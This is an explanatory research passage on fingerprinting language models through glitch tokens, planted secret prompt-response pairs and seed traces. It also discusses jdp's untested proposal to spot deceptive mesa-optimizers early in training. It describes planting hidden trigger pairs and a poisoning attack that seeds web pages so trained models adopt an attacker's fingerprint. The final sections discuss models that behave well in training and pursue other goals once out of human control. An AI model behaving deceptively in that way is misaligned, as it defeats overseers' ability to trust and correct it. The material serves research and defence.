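A repair such as GlitchPatch could be a bigger threat to a UTF pair than fine-tuning. The secret input consists entirely of tokens that the repair is designed to replace, and if it replaces even a few of them, the model receives a sequence it never learned. This can happen even if the person applying the repair doesn't know the secret. Planting the pair also interferes with the natural fingerprint, because the tokens in the pair get some training and may lose their old wrong answers.

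### Thousands of planted questions

An owner who reveals a pair as proof also shows other companies what to block, so a single pair soon stops being useful. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Their secret inputs are ordinary English text of 16 tokens, so a filter for strange strings won't catch them.

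The planted answers are sensible but unusual. For "What is the official language of Germany?", the answer might be "Deutsch" instead of "German". To choose an answer, the method excludes the model's most likely next tokens, which together make up 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. Before they were planted, these answers had an average probability of 1.4% under the model. Because they are already plausible, learning them requires a smaller change to the model than learning random answers.

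A smaller share of the planted answers survives as the number of pairs grows. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset, the model still gave 77% of 1,024 planted answers and more than 60% of 8,192, or about 5,000. When the pairs were English questions with random answers, only 8.9% of 1,024 survived under the same conditions. There is also a trade-off between survival and model quality. During planting, Nasery and colleagues keep the weights close to the original and mix in text generated by the base model. Without these safeguards, 97.1% of the 1,024 answers survived, but the benchmark score fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

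Having many pairs makes it possible to tolerate losses and still avoid false matches. Suppose the owner tests M pairs and claims a model if at least m answers match. If each answer was a random choice among k possibilities, the chance of wrongly claiming an unmarked model is at most

e^(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

provided that m is greater than M/k. With k = 3 and a requirement of 60% matches, this limit is 24% for 10 pairs but less than one in a million for 100 pairs. The real risk should be lower, since the planted answers are unusual ones.

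An owner can also plant a different selection of pairs in each copy given to a business partner. This helps trace a leak to one copy, which natural glitch tokens cannot do because every copy inherits the same ones. Cooperating partners could try to defeat this by running their copies side by side and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each pair into a random subset of the copies, so that even cooperating partners have some pairs in common. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three cooperating partners, they almost always identified at least one of the three once the total exceeded 2,048 pairs, with about 500 in each copy.

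| | RAFP | UTF | Nasery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the weights | no | yes | yes |
| Who can prepare it | anyone with the base's weights | the owner, before release | the owner, before release |
| Secret input | 32 improbable tokens | 11 to 15 under-trained tokens | 16 tokens of ordinary English |
| Number per model | 10 | 1 | up to 24,576 |
| Survival after fine-tuning | 92% to 100% in controlled tests | the pair survived on all four datasets | more than 60% of 8,192 |

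### Acting before release, and faking a match

A planted pair is useful only if the owner added it before releasing the weights, because adding one later doesn't change the copies others already have. Outsiders who want to know where a chatbot came from can't use planted pairs unless the owner shares them. Natural glitch tokens and RAFP prompts also work on models whose developers never thought about fingerprints.

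But naturally under-trained tokens are not secret, so anyone can search an open model for them, collect its wrong answers and train an unrelated model to give the same ones. The *UTF* results suggest that this could be quick, since training on one pair took as little as six minutes. A seller might do it to pass off a weaker model as a descendant of a better-known one. The easiest defence is to test many obscure strings with varied wording, because the forger would have to anticipate them all.

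Secret prompts are harder to imitate, but an owner has to prove that they existed before the dispute. Tsai and colleagues therefore suggest publishing a cryptographic hash of each fingerprint before release. A hash is a short code calculated from the text that lets others verify the text later without revealing it now.

They also describe a way to abuse this system. An attacker invents a prompt and response, publishes the hash and puts many copies of the pair on public websites. If a developer trains a model on those pages, it may give the attacker's response, and the attacker holds the earlier hash. Tsai and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning a model on such a pair until it always gave the intended response. Longer fingerprints needed more training examples, but a 54-token fingerprint still needed fairly few. They recommend using long fingerprints and thoroughly removing duplicates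 from the training text.

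## What the shared behaviour shows about base and fine-tuned models

A tester can identify the base model without knowing why the tuned model gives the same wrong answer, but the reason matters more than the match to anyone studying how training shapes a model. A base model and its tuned version have at least three things in common, and each could explain the shared answer.

Both models were trained from the same random starting weights. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, janus offered a "handwavy guess" that these weights determine the wrong word. The embedding of an unseen token might stay close to its random starting value, which could by chance lie near the embedding of a real concept. The model would then treat " SolidGoldMagikarp" as related to distributing. If so, models should respond alike to such tokens when they share starting weights and differently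 when they don't.

Both models also share the same pretraining. Pretraining shapes the layers that turn an unusual embedding into an answer, and it may teach a model a default response to tokens it can't interpret. Two models trained on the same text could then produce the same wrong answer even if they started from different random weights. DeepSeek-V3 responds to many unrelated tokens with "►▼", which looks more like a learned default than an accident of each token's embedding.

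The tuned model's weights are the base's final weights with small changes, so the tuned model should behave much like the base on any input that the tuning examples don't cover, whatever made the base behave that way. This is enough to explain why text-davinci-003 favours the same word as code-davinci-002, but not why code-davinci-002 favours it. That preference must come from the starting weights, the pretraining or both.

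### Why the GPT-3 experiment cannot decide

A tuned model and its true base share their starting weights, their pretraining and most of what is in their final weights, so any of the three could explain why they behave alike on under-trained tokens. A mismatch with a wrong candidate doesn't narrow this down much, because the candidate usually differs from the tuned model in all three.

Similar training text apparently doesn't lead every base model to the same wrong answer, though the evidence is weak. OpenAI probably trained ada, babbage, curie and davinci on much the same text, yet only curie gave "Go" a noticeable probability after " SolidGoldMagikarp". The four models differ in size, so they can't have had identical starting weights. But size alone could also explain the disagreement, because a larger model learns different things from the same text.

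### An experiment that could

To separate the explanations, researchers need models that share only some of these things. Suppose they train four small base models of the same design, one for each combination of two random seeds and two collections of text. A seed is a number that determines the software's random choices, so models with the same seed start with the same weights. The researchers remove the same 100 tokens from both collections, ask each trained model to repeat them, and count how often two models give the same wrong word.

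| Pair of models | What they share | Agreement if starting weights decide | Agreement if pretraining decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| same seed, different text | starting weights | high | low |
| different seeds, same text | pretraining | low | high |
| different seeds, different text | design and vocabulary | low | low |
| a base and its tuned version | all three | high | high |

The third row shows the agreement to expect between unrelated models, and the last row shows the agreement when one model inherits the other's weights. If unrelated models agree on about 5 of the 100 tokens, that number typically varies by about two by chance, so 15 agreements in another row would stand out. This assumes that the tokens are fairly independent, which earlier evidence gives some reason to doubt. Using several seeds would also be safer than using two.

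Even a high count for the same seed would not confirm janus's account, because that account is specifically about the embeddings. To test it, the researchers would give two models the same starting embeddings but different starting values everywhere else, then do the reverse. The models would also need untied embeddings trained without weight decay, so that the embeddings of unseen tokens keep their starting values.

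There seems to be no published result of this kind for under-trained tokens. Testing the Pythia versions with different seeds that Hu and colleagues used would be an easy first step, though Pythia has few under-trained tokens.

Both the data and the seed leave traces in a model's behaviour on ordinary text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier trained to distinguish three collections of web text. The classifier could often identify which collection a language model had been trained on, using only text that the model had written. The models included one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens from a single collection.

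But models trained on exactly the same data can still be told apart by the text they write, as Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) showed in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. Differences in model size, optimisation settings or even the random seed were enough to distinguish them. The seed might matter more for a token that the data never contained than for ordinary words, because training has had less opportunity to overwrite the seed's effect. That is a guess, and the layers that process the token were still trained on the data.

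### Untrained models already have favourite tokens

The best evidence that starting weights have a lasting effect comes from *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fed random sequences of tokens to untrained models and recorded which next token each model ranked first. A model with no bias towards particular tokens would rank each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary first about 0.002% of the time. The table gives the ID of the token most often ranked first, and how often it was, for sequences of three lengths.

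| Untrained model | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, small | 42 | 6336 (2.60%) | 30425 (4.85%) | 666 (5.20%) |
| GPT-2 design, small | 43 | 7328 (3.00%) | 7328 (5.25%) | 7328 (6.75%) |
| GPT-2 design, 1.2 billion weights | 42 | 23062 (3.95%) | 23062 (6.20%) | 23062 (6.35%) |
| GPT-2 design, 1.2 billion weights | 43 | 20694 (5.20%) | 20694 (7.45%) | 20694 (10.20%) |
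| Llama 2 design, small | 42 | 18219 (0.06%) | 19647 (0.06%) | 11048 (0.07%) |
| Llama 2 design, small | 43 | 6479 (0.09%) | 17743 (0.06%) | 21436 (0.07%) |

In the larger GPT-2 model, each seed has one clear favourite at every input length, and the favourite differs between the two seeds. In the small GPT-2 model, the favourite under seed 42 changes with input length. The effect is very weak in the Llama design. A share of 0.06%, or six sequences in 10,000, is only just above chance, and the favourite is different in every test. Li, Tong and colleagues describe the preference as consistent across designs, but their Llama figures hardly support the word "extreme", which they use for the effect in general.

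They trace the preference to the activation function, a simple operation that each layer applies to the numbers passing through it. One common version, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. If the inputs are random numbers from a standard bell curve, the outputs then have an average of 0.40 instead of zero, and their average square is 0.5. Two completely unrelated input vectors therefore come out partly aligned:

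cosine similarity ≈ 0.40² / 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The exact value is 1/π. A second such layer raises it to about 0.49, and attention can raise it much further. An untrained attention layer roughly averages the vectors of all the positions so far, which cancels what is particular to each one and preserves what they share. In a simplified model with ReLU followed by averaging over T positions, the similarity between two unrelated sequences becomes

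similarity = T / (T + π − 1)

For 128 positions this is 0.98. In a small GPT-2 model, the measured similarity was 0.46 with the usual components, 0.25 without the attention layers, and practically zero with attention alone.

The hidden states of an untrained model tend, whatever the input, to point in one shared direction, which depends on the random weights. The token whose output embedding lies closest to that direction repeatedly gets a high score. Li, Tong and colleagues used the direction alone to predict the top-scoring token in 100 untrained models, and were right in 76% of cases.

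### What survives training

Training on real text soon overrides these favourites, so looking for the same top token in a finished model would not work. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whatever remains, which compares two models in four steps.

1. Feed both models the same large set of random inputs. These are sequences of random vectors that take the place of token embeddings, so the models read no actual tokens.
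2. For each model, find the outputs with the lowest average scores, and keep those on both models' lists. An output can be a token's score or one of the numbers in the last hidden state.
3. For each output that remains, check whether the two models rank the inputs in the same order.
4. Compare these correlations with those from pairs of purely random tables, and declare a common origin if the p-value is below 0.01. The p-value is the chance of correlations at least this high if the models were unrelated.

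The third step uses Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of inputs and checks whether both models give the higher score to the same one:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Unrelated models have a τ of about 0, and identical models have a τ of 1. Tong and colleagues found an average τ of about 0.006 between a trained model and its own starting weights, which means that roughly 50.3% of the pairs were in the same order. Detecting a correlation this small takes thousands of random inputs.

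For the main experiment, Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer Llama-style models from four different seeds. They trained each on the same 10 billion or so tokens of OpenWebText, in the same order. They then compared each trained model with its own starting weights and with those of another seed, using p-values based on the last hidden state.

| Seed of the trained model | Against its own starting weights | Against another seed's starting weights |
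|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.00000002 | 0.39 |
| 123 | 0.000007 | 0.43 |
| 1000 | 0.0006 | 0.39 |
| 2000 | 0.0000000004 | 0.035 |

At the chosen limit, the test got all eight comparisons right. Tong and colleagues take the last column as evidence that training on the same data in the same order doesn't make models alike. It isn't a very demanding check of that, because the other seed's starting weights have never been trained, and shared data could hardly make a trained model resemble an untrained one.

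In a second experiment, which tests the point better, Tong and colleagues took the seed-1000 model trained on OpenWebText and looked for its descendants among models they had trained further on either children's stories or computer code. For each kind of text, there was one true descendant and one model that came from seed 123. The seed-123 models were trained on the same collections, but with OpenWebText in a different order. The test identified both true descendants, with p-values of practically zero, and rejected the other two models, with p-values of 0.73 or more. Four other methods of comparing weights or internal activations all missed the true descendant trained on code.

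This is good evidence that similar training text doesn't produce a match by itself, at least on this measure. But the true descendants of the seed-1000 model share its trained weights as a starting point, as well as its seed. The same is true of the published descendants of Llama 2 7B that the test recognised, including CodeLlama, which had a p-value of 0.002 after another 500 billion tokens of training. Identifying such models doesn't require a trace of the seed, since two methods that compare weights directly did as well as SeedPrints on a benchmark of 58 models.

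The ICLR version of *SeedPrints* (2026) describes the biases as "weak in magnitude" but detectable throughout training.

### What this means for janus's account

These experiments support the idea that a finished model carries a trace of its random starting weights, but not that the starting values of the embeddings decide which wrong word appears. When Li, Tong and colleagues compared favourite tokens between seeds, they kept the input embeddings and the output layer the same and changed only the layers in between, which was enough to change the favourite token in their models. The SeedPrints test bypasses the token embeddings completely by using random vectors as inputs.

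Those random vectors resemble glitch tokens in one respect. If a model has no weight decay on its embeddings, the embedding of an unseen token is also a random vector that the layers have never processed. But a SeedPrints input is like a sentence made entirely of such tokens, whereas janus put a single one into an ordinary English request. How a model handles a single glitch token may therefore depend much more on the surrounding words, which it learned to process in pretraining.

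The two effects also differ greatly in size. The correlation of 0.006 in SeedPrints is too small to notice in any single answer, but code-davinci-002 gave "dis" a probability of 32% where davinci gave it 0.04%. Starting weights can't explain such a gap unless they matter far more for unseen tokens than they do on average. They might, since training barely affects those tokens, but testing this would take something like the four-model experiment.

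### A comparison with subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is another case in which models pass on unintended behaviour. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it generate sequences of numbers. When they fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers, the student also comes to prefer owls, although owls never appear in the training data.

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on single tokens. A model's vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in its hidden states. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, 50,257 tokens share a space of 768 dimensions, in which at most 768 directions can be at right angles to each other. Many output embeddings therefore overlap, so raising one token's score also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, raising the score of "owl"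 also raises that of "087". A teacher with a preference for owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" also becomes slightly more likely to say "owl".

Zur and colleagues tested this by telling the model, without fine-tuning it, that it loved a certain number. With the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on numbers had worked for seven. But these pairings can't fully explain the effect. When they excluded every token with a probability below 5% from the teacher's output, the owl preference still passed to the student in about 28% of cases, down from 60%.

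If the explanation is broadly right, a trait should pass most easily between models that share a base. Two separately trained models would usually have different chance overlaps, so "087" might be linked to "owl" in the teacher and to something else in the student. This follows from the proposed mechanism, but Zur and colleagues do not compare students with different bases.

Subliminal learning is only partly like the behaviour of glitch tokens. The link between "087" and "owl" is as arbitrary as the one between " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "distribute", and related models are the most likely to share either link. But "087" is an ordinary token that the model reads and writes without trouble, and it affects the student through new training, whereas a tuned model inherits the weights that produce "distribute". Subliminal learning doesn't help to choose between the three explanations, because a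 teacher and student with a common base share their starting weights, their pretraining and most of their final weights.

If a developer trains one chatbot on the answers of another chatbot with the same base model, the two could become more alike in their responses to glitch tokens, even if no glitch token occurs in those answers. Nobody seems to have tested this, but such an effect would make it harder to tell whether one chatbot was fine-tuned from the other or both were fine-tuned directly from their shared base.

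### jdp's proposal for spotting dangerous models early

janus ran the GPT-3 experiment because of a more ambitious idea of jdp's, which had little to do with finding the origin of a chatbot. jdp wanted to use responses to strange inputs to recognise, early in training, a model that would later behave in dangerous ways.

The proposal is about mesa-optimizers. According to the definitions quoted in the discussion below the post, an optimizer searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is such a search, since it looks for weights that lower the loss. If training finds a model that itself runs such a search, that model is a mesa-optimizer. The definition doesn't imply that the model's objective is bad, as one commenter pointed out, though many people use the word as if it did. jdp was worried about a deceptive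 mesa-optimizer, which does its task properly during training and pursues a different objective once it is safely out of human control.

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Training runs on the same data can settle into different "basins", regions of possible weights with a low loss, separated by barriers where the loss is high.
2. Some of these basins correspond to different generalization strategies, meaning different ways of handling inputs unlike the training data. Deception would be one such strategy.
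3. A model enters its basin fairly early in training.
4. Models in different basins agree on ordinary inputs, because the data forces them to. They differ on strange inputs, so their answers to these reveal the basin.
5. Larger models add fewer and fewer new strategies. Researchers can therefore record the typical responses of bad strategies in models that are too small to be dangerous.
6. During a large training run, they test the model early. If its responses match a bad strategy, they stop the run and start again from another seed.

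One can look for a barrier between two models by averaging their weights:

barrier = loss of the averaged model − average loss of the two models

If two models each have a loss of 3.0 and the averaged model has a loss of 3.05, they are practically in the same basin. If its loss is 7, there is a barrier between them. The barrier may not be real, because two models can do the same calculations with their internal units in a different order, so jdp wanted to match up the units before averaging.

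jdp expected the test to be hard to cheat, mainly because it would take place before the model was clever enough to try. Stopping a run also gives the model no training signal from which it could learn to pass. And a model that simply refused to respond to anything unusual would do badly in training, where new ideas often look strange at first.

The post presents the GPT-3 result as encouraging. If a single odd token is enough to recognise models with the same starting weights, then recognising models with the same generalization strategy may be feasible too. But the tuned models also shared most of their final weights with their bases. jdp's plan requires recognising the same strategy in models that were trained separately and may differ in size, which is much harder.

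### Objections and replies

Several commenters found the idea exciting, and one thought it ought to just work if the strange inputs were varied enough. Another also called it promising but listed ways it could fail. To record how a bad strategy responds, researchers first need a model that they know has it. That model must be advanced enough to be a real mesa-optimizer, perhaps even a deceptive one, but still too weak to do harm. If models become dangerous suddenly at some level of ability, such a model may not exist. jdp mentioned a demonstration by another user, MadHatter, that a model can behave deceptively in this sense, but a model built to show a behaviour may respond to strange inputs differently from one that developed it unprompted.

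The same commenter worried about what happens if training strongly favours deception. Developers would then have to reject a great many runs, and any weakness in the test would matter more. If only one run in 100 were safe, a test that passed every safe run and caught 95% of the deceptive ones would pass 100 safe runs and 495 deceptive ones out of 10,000, so 83% of the models it approved would be deceptive. The outcome may also depend almost entirely on the training method rather than the seed, in which case starting again from another seed would not help.

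Another objection is that a useful test for deception would have to ignore harmless differences between models, so it would need to be much less sensitive than the test in the GPT-3 experiment. That test distinguished base models whose differences may well have been meaningless accidents of their starting weights. SeedPrints has since strengthened this objection by showing that a test can tell apart models that differ only in their random seeds.

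Other commenters asked how many kinds of model there might be. Mesa-optimizers could take very different forms, and a new one might match no recorded pattern. The number of basins could also grow with the size of the network. One reader asked how anyone would know which basins are good. Another struggled to think of suitable inputs, apart from the familiar one of telling a model that it suddenly has enormous power.

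The replies conceded much of this. According to one, these were plausible ways for the proposal to fail, and trying it would teach researchers something about training whatever the result. According to accompanying notes, models trained on the same data can probably end up in different basins, but it was unclear whether those differences include anything like honesty and deception. It was also unclear whether basins stay the same as models grow, since researchers had only analysed them in models that are very small by current standards. The notes add that there are mathematical reasons to think basins may merge in larger models. That would leave fewer patterns to record, but it might also merge good strategies with bad ones.

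The proposal as a whole appears to be untested. SeedPrints comes nearest to testing one part of it, because it recognised a model's origin at every checkpoint that Tong and colleagues tried, including early ones. But it did not measure how the models generalised. Its results may also count against jdp's plan, since models from different seeds did not match one another. If every seed has its own pattern, a pattern recorded from a small deceptive model would never turn up in a large one. A different measure might pick out something that deceptive models have in common. Researchers could look for such a measure with modest compute by training many small models from different seeds on a task where some learn the intended rule and others a shortcut, then checking whether early responses to glitch tokens predict which models learn the shortcut.
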